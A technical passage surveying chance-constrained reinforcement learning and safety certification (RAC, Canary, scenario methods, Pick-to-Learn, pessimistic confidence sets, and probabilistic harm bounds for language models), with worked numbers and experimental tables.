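RAC uses the same rank to divide the limit on the whole run into limits for each state. Suppose the total may exceed d on at most 5% of the runs through a state, and the cost so far has a rank of 0.97. RAC then requires the cost so far plus the 98% quantile of the remaining cost to be at most d. A run can exceed the budget only if its past cost is in the top 3% or its remaining cost is in the top 2%, which happens at most 5% of the time. This is the union bound applied to the past and the future, and it is conservative for the same reason as before. For a 95% quantile, it also gives no limit until the cost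 so far reaches a rank of 0.95. RAC enforces the state limits with a Lagrange multiplier, and Yang, Jin and colleagues accept that the division may reduce the reward.

They tested RAC on CVaR and worst-case limits, not on chance constraints. On two Safety Gym tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs had to be at most 25. RAC's averages were 20.0 and 13.0, while WCSAC's were 25.0 and 46.2. However, RAC earned lower rewards, −3.7 and −28.8, compared with 4.1 and 5.1 for WCSAC. In a simulated data centre where no run was supposed to exceed the budget, RAC exceeded it on 11.8% of runs, compared with 46.2% for an algorithm that limited the average cost.

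### Canary: a constraint on the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess give up on describing the tail. Their algorithm, Canary, learns only the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost, and enforces the earlier constraint from Cantelli's inequality in squared form:

(1/δ − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)² and μ ≤ d.

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign of d − μ, so without it a policy with an average cost far above the budget could pass. At δ = 0.02, the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the budget.

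The mean is an ordinary expected cost, but the variance also requires the average of C², which doesn't split across steps in the usual way. An earlier method, *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023), estimated it by averaging the squares of the quantiles from a distributional critic. Canary needs no such critic. It keeps track of yₜ, the discounted cost before step t, and uses the identity

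C² = Σ γᵗ(γᵗcₜ² + 2yₜcₜ).

For example, if two undiscounted steps cost 3 and 4, the first contributes 9 and the second contributes 16 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 40, for a total of 49, or 7². The average of C² is therefore the expected total of a new per-step cost, provided the state includes yₜ and the discount factor γᵗ. This enlarged state is nearly the same as the budget-augmented state, since the remaining budget is d − yₜ. A neural network takes yₜ as an input, so the designer doesn't need a table with an entry for every value.

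Substituting σ² = E[C²] − μ² turns the main condition into

B = (1/δ − 1)E[C²] + 2dμ − μ²/δ − d² ≤ 0.

Only the μ² term is not an expected cost, and Canary estimates it by squaring its estimate of μ.

The update builds on constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The agent uses runs of the current policy to estimate how the reward, μ and B would change under a slightly different one. These estimates become unreliable as the policies grow apart, so the new policy must stay within a trust region, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities is at most a small ε. Canary looks within this region for the policy with the highest estimated reward that keeps B ≤ 0 and μ ≤ d. In practice, it replaces the reward and constraints with linear approximations, which gives an exact formula for the step, and then shortens the step if necessary.

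Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets both conditions. Canary then chooses its update as follows:

- If no nearby policy has μ ≤ d, it lowers μ as far as it can.
- If some nearby policy has μ ≤ d but none of these has B ≤ 0, it lowers B as far as it can while keeping μ ≤ d.
- Otherwise it makes the normal update and maximises reward.

It restores the mean first because Cantelli's inequality says nothing useful about the chance constraint until the average is below the budget.

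For normal updates, Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's bound on how far a new policy can break its constraints. With a trust region of size ε,

μ ≤ d + Kα, where K = √(2ε)·γ/(1 − γ)²,

and

B ≤ K[(1/δ − 1)α̃ + 2|d|α + (2α/δ)(|μ_old| + α/(1 − γ))].

Here μ_old is the current policy's average cost. The number α is the largest difference, over all enlarged states, between the expected cost of acting once under the new policy and then following the current one, and the expected cost of following the current one throughout. The number α̃ is the same quantity for the new per-step cost.

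The bound is loose. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, K is about 1,400, so even α = 0.1 would allow an average cost 140 above the budget. At γ = 1, which Tangri and Calliess used for the costs in all their training experiments, K is infinite and the bound places no limit on the average cost. The bound also omits the error from estimating costs with finite samples. None of the three kinds of update guarantees that the next policy satisfies the chance constraint.

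### Safety and reward in the tests

The main experiment set a tolerance of 2% and used 30 seeds for each of three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, the battery-limited, ant-like robot described earlier earns reward for running forward. In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a target while avoiding hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 16-tile grid, and each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to its total cost. The budgets were 150, 100 and 5.5, respectively.

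Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has no constraint. CPO limits the average of the violation indicator. CPPO limits CVaR with a Lagrange multiplier, and CVaR-CPO limits it with a trust region and a distributional critic. Each cell below gives the violation probability, the share of safe seeds and the reward.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
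|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%; 100%; 81 | 1.1%; 87%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 87%; 0.67 |
| CPO | 3.0%; 0%; 203 | 6.0%; 0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 7%; 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%; 3%; 48 | 4.5%; 47%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 0%; 1.0 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%; 0%; 123 | 1.5%; 87%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 53%; 0.93 |
| PPO | 69.4%; 0%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 0%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 0%; 1.0 |

Canary was the most reliable method overall, although CVaR-CPO had as many safe seeds on PointGoal. But Canary gave up a lot of reward. On EcoAnt, it earned 81, compared with 203 for CPO, whose violation probability was 3%. This difference doesn't measure exactly how much reward must be given up for safety, because the experiment doesn't show the highest reward possible at a violation probability of 2%. Canary probably gave up more than necessary, since its violation probability on EcoAnt was only a tenth of the tolerance.

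The two methods with CVaR limits often broke the chance constraint, even though a CVaR limit in theory guarantees that the constraint is met. The guarantee holds only if the method estimates CVaR accurately and meets the limit.

A seed counted as safe if its violation probability averaged at most 2% over the second half of training, so individual policies within a safe seed could exceed the tolerance. Unsafe seeds may also have exceeded it by a wide margin. On IcyLake, Canary averaged 1.6% across seeds, but the reported standard error implies that at least one seed averaged about 5% or more.

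Canary often failed to meet its stricter constraint. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed had an average B above zero in the second half of training, and the typical margins were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations instead of seven. Most of these policies still satisfied the chance constraint, because their cost distributions had much lighter upper tails than the worst case that Cantelli's inequality allows for. The experiments showed this, but the inequality did not guarantee it. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds did meet the stricter constraint, and the optimiser made those policies more cautious than the constraint required.

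A normal distribution with the same mean and variance understated the risk on EcoAnt by a factor of about a million. On PointGoal, it would predict a violation probability about 30,000 times lower than the measured one. Tangri and Calliess left WCSAC out of the comparison because, unlike the other methods, it reuses old experience, so the experiment doesn't show how WCSAC itself would have performed.

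### Why moments are less noisy

Tangri and Calliess argue that Canary has a second advantage besides caution. Suppose a batch has N runs, the tolerance is δ = 0.02, the policy exceeds the budget on 1% of runs, and every run uses some energy. The number of runs that contribute to each estimate is then very different:

| Estimate | Runs that contribute | Expected number | With N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
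| Violation indicator | runs over budget | qN | 1 |
| CVaR | the worst δ share of runs | δN | 2 |
| Mean and variance | runs with any cost | fN | 100 |

Here f is the probability that a run has a cost above zero. Under their assumptions, the variance of each estimate, relative to the square of the quantity it estimates, is inversely proportional to the expected number of contributing runs, for both the constraint and its gradient. As δ shrinks, the first two estimates become noisier but the third does not. Measurements on IcyLake showed the same pattern, even though the algorithms tested used learned critics, which the theory leaves out. In a separate IcyLake test with a budget of 15, Canary's training speed hardly depended on the tolerance. At every tolerance tested, Canary took a median of about 20,000 steps to reduce the violation probability from 30% to 10%.

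Canary has this advantage only when costs are dense, meaning that f is greater than δ. Energy use is dense because every run consumes some energy. Time on the tram tracks may not be dense, since a careful robot rarely touches them. If only 1% of runs have any cost, the mean and variance also depend on that 1%, so Canary loses its advantage.

Dense costs are not enough either. Policy B from the earlier comparison costs 9 on 96% of runs and 1,000 on the rest. Every run has a cost, but the rare high-cost runs account for 99.8% of the average of C², so the relative variance of an estimate of that average is about 24/N, the same as for counting violations. Tangri and Calliess exclude such cases by assuming that the spread of costs among the contributing runs, relative to their average, stays bounded as violations become rarer. This assumption is reasonable for a battery that drains a little at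 every step, but not for a robot that occasionally has a very high-cost breakdown.

Even when the moments are easy to estimate, Cantelli's inequality requires a margin that grows as the tolerance δ shrinks, from seven standard deviations at δ = 0.02 to 31.6 at δ = 0.001.

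## How much data a guarantee needs

None of the training methods described so far guarantees that the final policy meets its chance constraint. A designer who wants a guarantee has to get it from data, and the amount needed depends on whether the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the data.

### Testing one policy

The simplest test runs a finished policy n times and accepts it if no run exceeds the budget. If the policy's violation probability q is above the tolerance δ, it passes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is less than (1 − δ)ⁿ. To keep the certification error at or below ζ, the designer needs

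(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ ζ, or n ≥ ln(1/ζ) / ln(1/(1 − δ)).

At ζ = 0.05, this takes 59 runs for δ = 0.05, 299 for δ = 0.01 and 2,995 for δ = 0.001, or roughly 3/δ. Reducing ζ takes far fewer additional runs than reducing δ. With δ = 0.05, a certification error ζ of one in a million takes only 270 runs.

The designer can also permit some violations. A test that accepts up to k violations in n runs needs

Σ C(n, j) δʲ(1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ ζ, summed over j from 0 to k,

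where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The left side is the probability that a policy with q = δ passes. With δ and ζ both at 0.05, the designer can permit one violation in 93 runs, two in 124 or nine in 311. The designer has to fix n and k beforehand. Someone who runs 59 tests, sees one violation and then continues to 93 has given a bad policy two chances to pass.

A policy that meets the 5% limit can also fail the test. One with q = 0.01 has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a violation, and one with q = 0.04 has a 9% chance. A test needs about 3,700 runs to accept the policy with q = 0.04 nine times out of ten, and about 15,600 if q is 0.045. Halving the margin between q and δ roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, a relationship that also appears in the theory of learning below.

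### Choosing a policy on the same runs

The calculation assumes that the designer chose the policy without seeing the test runs. Suppose training produces 1,000 policies, each of which exceeds the budget on 10% of runs, twice the tolerance. If each policy is tested on its own 59 runs, it has a 0.2% chance of passing them all without a violation. The chance that at least one policy does so is 86%, and a designer who picks that policy would wrongly conclude that it meets the tolerance. Testing a single policy on the runs it was trained on causes the same problem, because training adjusts the policy to those runs.

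One remedy is to test each of the M candidates at an error of ζ/M, so that the probability of wrongly accepting any of them is at most ζ. The number of runs per candidate grows only with the logarithm of M, so 1,000 candidates need 194 runs each instead of 59. But a neural network has far too many possible settings to count this way.

The other remedy is to test on fresh data. Once training has fixed the policy, 59 new runs are enough, however the designer arrived at it. In a simulator this is usually the best choice. But Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* that when runs are expensive, each one set aside for testing is one fewer for training. Retraining after a failed test also creates a new candidate policy. If a designer makes up to ten attempts, each tested on fresh runs with ζ = 0.05, the chance of accepting a bad policy can be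 as high as 40%.

### The scenario approach

In some problems, the designer can choose a plan and certify it with the same data. Suppose a robot's route is fixed and the designer only has to choose the size of its battery. The designer records the charge used on 59 days and buys the smallest battery that would have been enough on all of them. This battery falls short on more than 5% of future days only if none of the 59 recorded days was among the most demanding 5%, which has a probability of just under 5%. Choosing the battery this way takes no more data than testing one chosen in advance, because the choice depends only on the day that used the most charge.

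The scenario approach generalises this idea. The designer draws N scenarios, which are independent samples of whatever is random, and finds the best plan that meets the constraint in all of them. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) sets out the theory. A support scenario is one whose removal would change the solution. If the problem is convex and has v decision variables, it has at most v support scenarios, and the plan satisfies the chance constraint with probability at least 1 − ζ if

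Σ C(N, i) δⁱ(1 − δ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ ζ, summed over i from 0 to v − 1.

This is the condition for a test that permits v − 1 violations. Each extra variable therefore costs as much data as one more permitted violation: 59 scenarios for one variable, 93 for two and 311 for ten. A simpler formula, which asks for more data than necessary, is

N ≥ (2/δ)(ln(1/ζ) + v).

The result holds for any probability distribution, and the designer doesn't need to know which one applies.

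This method suits controllers that recompute a short plan at every step. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), each scenario can be a sampled sequence of disturbances over the planning horizon. A plan with 20 variables needs at most 920 scenarios at δ = ζ = 0.05.

In a neural network, however, every weight is a decision variable. For the lunar lander's network, which has roughly 125,000 weights, the simpler formula requires about 5 million runs. Even that many would not give a guarantee, because the cost is not a convex function of the weights and a nonconvex problem can have more support scenarios than variables. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) offers an alternative bound for problems with many variables. In an example with δ = 0.03 and ζ = 0.001, it requires less data than the standard bound when there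 are at least 573 variables. At 573 variables, the standard bound requires about 38,700 scenarios. A drawback of the alternative bound is that it grows with the square of 1/δ.

Paccagnan and colleagues avoid counting variables altogether. Their method, Pick-to-Learn, works with any training algorithm, including one for neural networks. It begins with an initial policy, a set of N recorded scenarios and an empty training set. It then repeats three steps:

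- find the unused scenario on which the current policy does worst;
- move that scenario into the training set;
- retrain the policy on the training set.

The process stops when the policy meets the constraint on every unused scenario. The bound on q then depends on how many scenarios the training set contains. With 500 scenarios and ζ = 0.05, a policy whose training set contains only ten of them has a violation probability of at most about 4.3%. If the training set grows to several hundred, the bound is of little use, and the designer can't know in advance how large it will get. The designer must also be able to replay a scenario, such as one day's winds, against each new policy. This is easy in a simulator but not with a physical robot, which meets different winds if it takes a different street.

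### Backoffs

Engineers often leave a safety margin by tightening the constraint during planning. If the requirement is g ≤ 0, they impose g + b ≤ 0 instead and call b the backoff. A robot with 100 units of charge might plan as if it had 90. Choosing b is difficult because a backoff that is too large sacrifices reward, while one that is too small allows too many violations.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, 2020) choose the backoffs by simulation. They first train a policy with no backoff and simulate it. The initial backoff for each constraint and time step is the gap between a high quantile of the constraint function g and its average. They multiply these backoffs by an adjustable factor for each constraint, retrain the policy, and simulate 1,000 runs to count how many stay within all the limits at every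 step. They then use the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial calculation, to turn this count into a lower bound on the probability of a safe run. Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate, adjusts the factors until the lower bound is as close as possible to the required probability.

The test case for the method is a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment. The controller sets the light and the inflow of nitrate, and must limit the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass. In one version, the designer knows the equations but not the exact parameters. In the other, the designer has only eight recorded runs and fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to them.

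| Simulator | Required safety | Safe runs, no backoff | Safe runs, with backoff | Final pigment, no backoff | Final pigment, with backoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Model fitted to eight runs | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The backoffs reduced pigment output by about 2% with known equations and 11% with the fitted model. These losses seem small for such a large gain in safety, although the experiment doesn't show how much pigment the best policy that meets the constraint could have produced.

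The stated confidence is slightly too high, because the search tries several backoffs and keeps one that does well in simulation. This is easy to correct. With 1,000 runs, a requirement of 99% safety at 99% confidence permits two violations, and a correction for 18 candidates would permit one. Testing the chosen backoff on a fresh set of simulated runs would also work. The case with the fitted model has a more serious weakness. The test runs come from the model, so the confidence level does not account for error in the model that comes from having data on only eight reactor runs, and simulating even a million runs would not reduce that error.

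### Confidence sets around each transition

Lu and Yi account for the model's errors. Their learner can sample outcomes for any state and action, as a designer with a simulator can. It draws n next states for each state–action pair and uses their observed frequencies as the estimate P̂(· | s, a).

The true probabilities probably differ from P̂ a little. The learner therefore keeps every distribution p that is close enough to the observed frequencies:

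Σ P̂(s′) ln(P̂(s′)/p(s′)) ≤ κ, with κ = [(d₀ − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(|S||A|/ζ)]/n.

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P̂ to p. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and d₀ is a known limit on how many states can follow any one pair. With probability at least 1 − ζ, these sets contain the true distributions for all the pairs at once. A set may include distributions that give some probability to next states the learner has never observed. In the power-storage test described below, a next state that never appeared in 5,000 samples could still have a probability of up to 0.7%.

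The learner then uses the same recursion for the violation probability as a designer who knows the transitions, except that at every step it assumes the worst distribution in the set:

q̄(s, b, h) = max over p in the set for (s, a) of Σ p(s′) · q̄(s′, b − c, h + 1), with a = π(s, b, h).

If the sets contain the true distributions, q̄ is never below q. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the two are equal. At any earlier step, q is the average of its next values under the true distribution. To get q̄, we replace those values with the next values of q̄, which are at least as high, and the true distribution with the worst one in the set. Neither change can lower the average.

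In the three-street example, suppose the robot doesn't know that going fast causes an incident with probability 0.2, and can only conclude from its data that the probability is at most 0.22. The policy that slows down on the third street after exactly one incident then has a pessimistic violation probability of 0.22² ≈ 0.048, which is within the 5% tolerance. The "always fast" policy fails because its pessimistic violation probability is 0.124. If the upper limit were 0.23, the robot would have to reject both policies. The robot would need about 10,300 observations of driving fast on a street to lower the limit to 0.22 with Lu and Yi's formula, assuming that all three streets share one unknown probability.

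The same figure of 0.22 worked for both policies and would work for any other, so Lu and Yi don't need a union bound over policies. The guarantee can fail only if some true distribution lies outside its set, which depends on the samples, not on the policy. If every set contains its true distribution, the pessimistic calculation is valid for all policies at once, including one the learner picks after studying the data. The union bound therefore covers |S||A| state-action pairs, whereas the number of deterministic policies is |A| raised to the number of entries in the budget table.

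### How many samples learning takes

After computing q̄, the learner picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass the pessimistic test. Lu and Yi prove that, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor of d₀, it is enough to draw a total number of samples of order

|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

With probability at least 1 − ζ, the returned policy then satisfies the original chance constraint without slack. Its reward is within ε of a reference policy's, plus any solver error. The reference policy is the best one whose violation probability, measured with rounded costs, is at most δ − ρ. A smaller safety margin ρ allows a better reference policy. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps.

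The term with ε is the number of samples needed to estimate rewards, and it has the same order as in an MDP without constraints. The term with ρ is the number needed to establish safety. Halving ρ quadruples it, just as halving the margin did in the test of a single policy. A longer horizon increases the reward term more than the safety term. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the reward term by 1,000 and the safety term by 10, because errors in the transition probabilities shift the probabilities of whole runs. A violation counts for at most 1 in any run, while the total reward can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the same shift causes a larger error in the reward. The number of samples needed grows with the square of that error.

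An earlier bound, which Yi and Lu published with Chenye Wu in 2025, grew with |S|² and with 1/(1 − γ)⁴. Lu and Yi also prove that the new bound can't be improved much. In their hard example for safety, each state has one action that is slightly safer than the rest, and a learner must find it in nearly every state to stay within the tolerance. Each sample provides information of order (1 − γ)ρ² about whether an action is the safer one. The learner therefore needs about 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) samples for each of the |S||A| state-action pairs, whatever method it uses. A similar example for rewards gives the other term in the bound.

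Chance constraints are therefore much harder to compute with than expected-cost constraints, but they don't necessarily require much more data. This conclusion depends on two assumptions.

Lu and Yi assume a planning oracle, a solver that finds the best policy passing the pessimistic test, or one within a known distance of it. It searches a finite class of deterministic policies that the designer fixes before sampling. The theorem covers only the number of samples needed, not the computing time for this NP-hard problem.

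They also assume that at most d₀ states can follow any given pair, where d₀ is small and known to the designer. This assumption suits a battery that moves between a few charge levels better than a robot in gusty wind, which could end up in any of hundreds of positions. In the power-storage test, d₀ was 4. If any of the 176 states could have followed any pair, κ would have been about 42 times larger at 5,000 samples.

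### The power-storage test

The experiment used a standard model of a small power grid with 14 nodes, called buses, and a 48 MWh battery at bus 14. Each of the 176 states combines one of 11 charge levels, one of four periods of the day and one of four levels of demand. The five actions are to charge or discharge the battery at either of two speeds, or to leave it idle. Cost measures how badly the transmission lines are overloaded. The constraint allowed the discounted total cost, with γ = 0.85, to exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs.

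The baseline was an expected-cost constraint based on Markov's inequality: an average cost of at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 guarantees the chance constraint. It used the same confidence sets, and it could also mix policies at random. Lu and Yi ran 60 trials for each sample size:

| Samples per state–action pair | Chance constraint | Expected-cost baseline |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 | no policy in any trial | no policy in any trial |
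| 1,500 | a policy in 59 trials | no policy in any trial |
| 4,000 | the best policy in 52 trials | no policy in any trial |
| 5,000 | the best policy in all 60 trials | no policy in any trial |
| 10,000 | the best policy in all 60 trials | no policy in any trial |
| 20,000 | the best policy in all 60 trials | a policy in all 60 trials |

Every policy that the chance-constrained method returned met the constraint under the true model, and the best one earned a reward of 4.4638. The baseline's average reward rose to 4.4549 with a million samples per pair, but it could not have exceeded 4.4553 even with a perfect model. More data can't close the 0.0085 gap between that limit and the best policy's reward, because the gap comes from the baseline's use of the easier constraint.

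That gap is only 0.2% of the reward, so the advantage in this test is mostly the smaller amount of data. In a second experiment, on an artificial problem with eight decision points, the baseline earned 11% less than the best policy. Markov's inequality is the crudest of the common substitutes, and a baseline that limited the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) would probably have come closer to the best policy.

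The experiment doesn't test the main theoretical advantage either, because the learner chose among only 145 policies, nearly all of them simple threshold rules. Correcting for 145 candidates adds few samples to a direct test. The method used 5,000 samples for each of 880 pairs, or 4.4 million transitions, which is enough for about 630 direct test runs of every candidate. The method should save much more when there are too many policies to test, but the planning oracle's problem is then harder to solve.

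The theorem's constants also make it require far more samples than the experiment needed. With the experiment's margin of ρ = 0.0035, the condition in the proof requires about 10 billion samples per pair. The formula is therefore better for predicting how the requirement grows than for deciding how many samples to collect. Because the safety guarantee holds at every sample size, a designer can collect some data, run the pessimistic test and see whether any policy passes.

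### Learning without a model

Lu and Yi's second algorithm does not estimate transition probabilities. It trains a random policy by policy gradient, with the remaining budget as an input, and aims for a violation probability of δ − 2ρ to leave room for error. After training, it picks one of the policies from the training history at random and tests it on

M = 2 ln(2m/ζ)/ρ²

fresh runs for each of the m constraints. It accepts the policy if every estimated violation probability is at most δ − ρ/2. Otherwise it returns "unresolved", which means that the test could not establish safety, not that the policy is unsafe.

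The safety guarantee comes entirely from the fresh runs, so it doesn't depend on how well training went. Lu and Yi prove that, under several smoothness conditions, training approaches a policy that no small change would improve. But that policy may still earn little reward or fail the test.

In the artificial problem, δ was 0.13 and ρ was again 0.0035. Training took 168 million simulated runs and the test took 602,267. The estimated violation probability was 0.1262, below the limit of 0.12825, so the algorithm accepted the policy. Its true violation probability was 0.1260. It earned 4.30, compared with 4.51 for the best random policy Lu and Yi found. The formula for M also gives more test runs than necessary, since an exact binomial test with about 60,000 runs would accept such a policy nine times out of ten.

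### When the environment changes

All these guarantees assume that the agent will work in the environment that produced the data. Lu and Yi draw their samples from the same transition probabilities under which the policy later runs, and Paccagnan and colleagues assume that past and future scenarios are independent draws from one distribution. The certification error ζ doesn't account for changes in the environment, so more data from the old environment doesn't help.

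Suppose the delivery robot runs out of charge on 40% of stormy days and 1% of calm ones. In summer, when 2% of days are stormy, its violation probability is 1.8%, so it will probably pass a test with a 5% tolerance. In winter, when 20% of days are stormy, the same robot with the same policy has a violation probability of 8.8%.

A designer who can bound the change can allow for it. If no event's probability changes by more than 0.03, a policy certified at 5% has a violation probability of at most 8%. The designer could also enlarge the sets in the pessimistic recursion to include the expected changes, which would reduce the reward somewhat. In both cases the bound has to come from knowledge of the environment, because the old data contain no information about the change.

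Testing stormy and calm days separately is often more practical. If the tests show failure rates of at most 45% on stormy days and 2% on calm ones, the robot meets the 5% limit as long as no more than about 7% of days are stormy. The operator can then watch the weather records and ground the robot when storms become too frequent. This guarantee covers only the conditions the designer thought to test, and an ageing battery or a newly closed bridge would change both failure rates.

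Independence can fail too, even when the environment doesn't change. Fifty-nine consecutive days in one calm spell provide much less evidence than 59 days spread over a year, though the formula gives the same result for both.

For a language model, the prompt is part of the environment. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the binomial calculation to put an upper bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The only randomness is in how the model samples its words. A classifier, a list of words or a human judge decides what counts as harmful. In the paper's tests, the bounds ranged from about 4% to 28%. They were this high because each was based on only 1,000 generated tokens (words or parts of words), enough for roughly 10 to 100 answers.

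They also calculate a lower bound. The model assigns a known probability to every possible next token, so they can calculate the probability of any particular answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. The true probability is at least this sum, because any harmful answers the search missed could only add to it. The highest lower bound in the tests was about one in 750,000, whereas ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and gave a lower bound of zero. A lower bound above the tolerance would prove that the model breaks the limit for that prompt, but one below the tolerance doesn't prove that the model meets it. Both bounds apply only to the prompt tested, and Nazeri and colleagues leave extending them to a distribution of prompts for future work.

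## What an optimal policy does with its permitted failures

A policy that meets a tolerance of δ = 5% may still exceed the cost budget on one run in twenty. The chance constraint doesn't specify which runs those are, so an optimal policy risks exceeding the budget where doing so gains the most reward per unit of risk.

In the three-street example, the best policy uses four percentage points of its 5% allowance to go fast on the second street after an incident on the first, which gains 6 per unit of violation probability. It uses the last point to go fast on the third street after exactly one incident, which gains 5 per unit. The rate is higher on the second street because a robot that exceeds its budget there can also go fast on the third street without adding to the violation probability.

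### Failing on purpose

If failed runs cost less than safe ones, the best policy may choose actions that are certain to fail. In the earlier two-action example, the best policy takes the free action, which always fails, on half of its runs.

Schmid and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger problems. In one, a simulated vehicle had to stay out of a restricted area with 90% probability. When noise pushed it into the area, the optimal policy kept driving through, because the run already counted as unsafe. An older method, which penalizes every unsafe step, made the vehicle leave as fast as possible. Both policies kept 90% of runs safe, but the average cost was 7,260 under the optimal policy and 7,580 under the other.

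A second problem was to catch as much fish as possible over 100 periods while keeping at least 13 units of fish in a reservoir with a probability of 75%. Below that level, the population almost never recovers. The optimal policy fished harder early on and tried to catch whatever remained when a collapse was likely. It caught 130.1 units. The older method's policy caught 121.7 units. It waited until near the end, when few penalties could still accumulate, and then deliberately crashed the population. Schmid and colleagues conclude that the standard problem suits tasks that restart repeatedly from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters once the agent has violated it.

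### Counting only the cost of safe runs

In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), Schmid, Miller and colleagues propose ignoring the cost of unsafe runs, since nobody cares how much battery charge a crashed quadcopter used. (Cost here means the quantity the designer minimises, not one with a budget.) The new problem is

minimise E_π[a · cost] subject to E_π[a · 1{the run is safe}] ≥ 1 − δ.

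The planner chooses the policy and a weight a between 0 and 1 for each run. An unsafe run does not help satisfy the constraint, so the planner gives it a weight of 0, which removes its cost from the calculation.

The planner gives very expensive safe runs a weight of 0, as well as unsafe ones. If it counted every safe run, a robot on an unusually expensive run could improve its score by crashing. With these weights, crashing on such a run brings no benefit, but neither does staying safe, so policies with different levels of safety can tie. A second optimisation picks the safest of them. In the two-action example, always taking the costly action ties with the half-and-half mixture but succeeds on 50% of runs instead of 25%.

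Schmid, Miller and colleagues add the cost so far to the state, along with a record of whether the run has been safe. They also add an artificial decision at the end of each run about whether to count it. Counting a run adds its cost to the objective and, if the run was safe, adds 1 to the constraint. Both quantities now depend only on the final state and the final decision, so the problem becomes an ordinary constrained MDP, which the usual search for λ solves. For a given λ, the best final decision is to count only safe runs that cost less than a threshold.

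Continuous states need a grid, which introduces an error because the planner treats every point in a cell alike. The paper proves that

true probability of safety ≥ planned probability − N·h·V·Δ,

where N is the number of steps, Δ is the diameter of the largest cell and V is roughly the volume of the safe set. The constant h limits how fast the probability density of the next state can change with the current state. A designer can raise the planned probability by the size of this error, and a grid with cells half as wide halves it. But the bound is very loose. For the noise and grid in the tests below, it comes to several thousand, and it would have to be under 0.4 to be useful. The evidence that those policies were safe enough therefore comes from simulation.

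In the tests, a simulated robot had 15 steps to reach a target without touching an obstacle, and had to succeed with a probability of 60%. Cost was the sum of its commanded speeds. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs on each of four maps:

| Map | Standard: safe runs | Standard: failed runs | Standard: all runs | Safe-optimal: safe runs | Safe-optimal: failed runs | Safe-optimal: all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
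| Simple | 16.38 | 0.96 | 9.84 | 16.23 | 6.85 | 12.53 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 | 0.68 | 9.46 | 14.31 | 6.75 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 0.72 | 8.47 | 12.63 | 6.83 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 0.73 | 5.85 | 7.04 | 4.10 | 5.93 |

Under the standard policy, failed runs cost almost nothing because the robot stayed near the start, and on the other runs it took a long, cautious route. Under the safe-optimal policy, the robot failed only when it tried to pass close to obstacles and hit one or ran out of time. On the Balls map, the safe-optimal policy's safe runs cost 24% less than the standard policy's, and its average cost over all runs was about 1% higher. On the Simple map, the average over all runs rose by 27%, with almost no gain on safe runs. The averages imply success rates between about 56% and 62%, so a difference as small as that between 16.23 and 16.38 means little.

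The standard policy did not use its permitted risk to lower the cost of deliveries. When the required safety varied, the cost of a safe run stayed the same, and only the number of runs on which the robot stayed near the start changed. With the safe-optimal method on the Simple-Slit map, by contrast, the average cost of a safe run was 12.41 at a success rate of 46% and 16.99 at 96%. The robot took a shortcut through a narrow gap at the lower success rate and went around at the higher one.

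The researchers also trained neural networks on the same problem by reinforcement learning. Safe runs had a higher cost than under dynamic programming on three of the four maps, and the robot never learned to use the gap on the Simple-Slit map.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues still consider the standard form reasonable when violations are reversible. A building that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer afternoon can cool down again, and the energy saved is a real saving. But an airline gains nothing from the fuel saved by a plane that crashes. The choice also depends on who pays for failed runs. A company that pays for the robot's electricity whether or not the parcel arrives should care about the average over all runs, which was higher under the safe-optimal policy on every map. It could instead add a price for each failed delivery to the cost, which makes giving up less attractive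 but requires the company to set that price.

### Uneven risk within a run

Even without deliberate failure, an optimal policy spreads its allowance unevenly. In the three-street example, the best policy's violation probability starts at 5%, then rises to 22.5% if there is an incident on the first street and falls to 0.625% if there is not. The average is still 0.2 × 22.5% + 0.8 × 0.625% = 5%. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) proves in general that a policy's remaining probability of safety keeps the same average throughout a mission, but with no guarantee for any particular state along the way.

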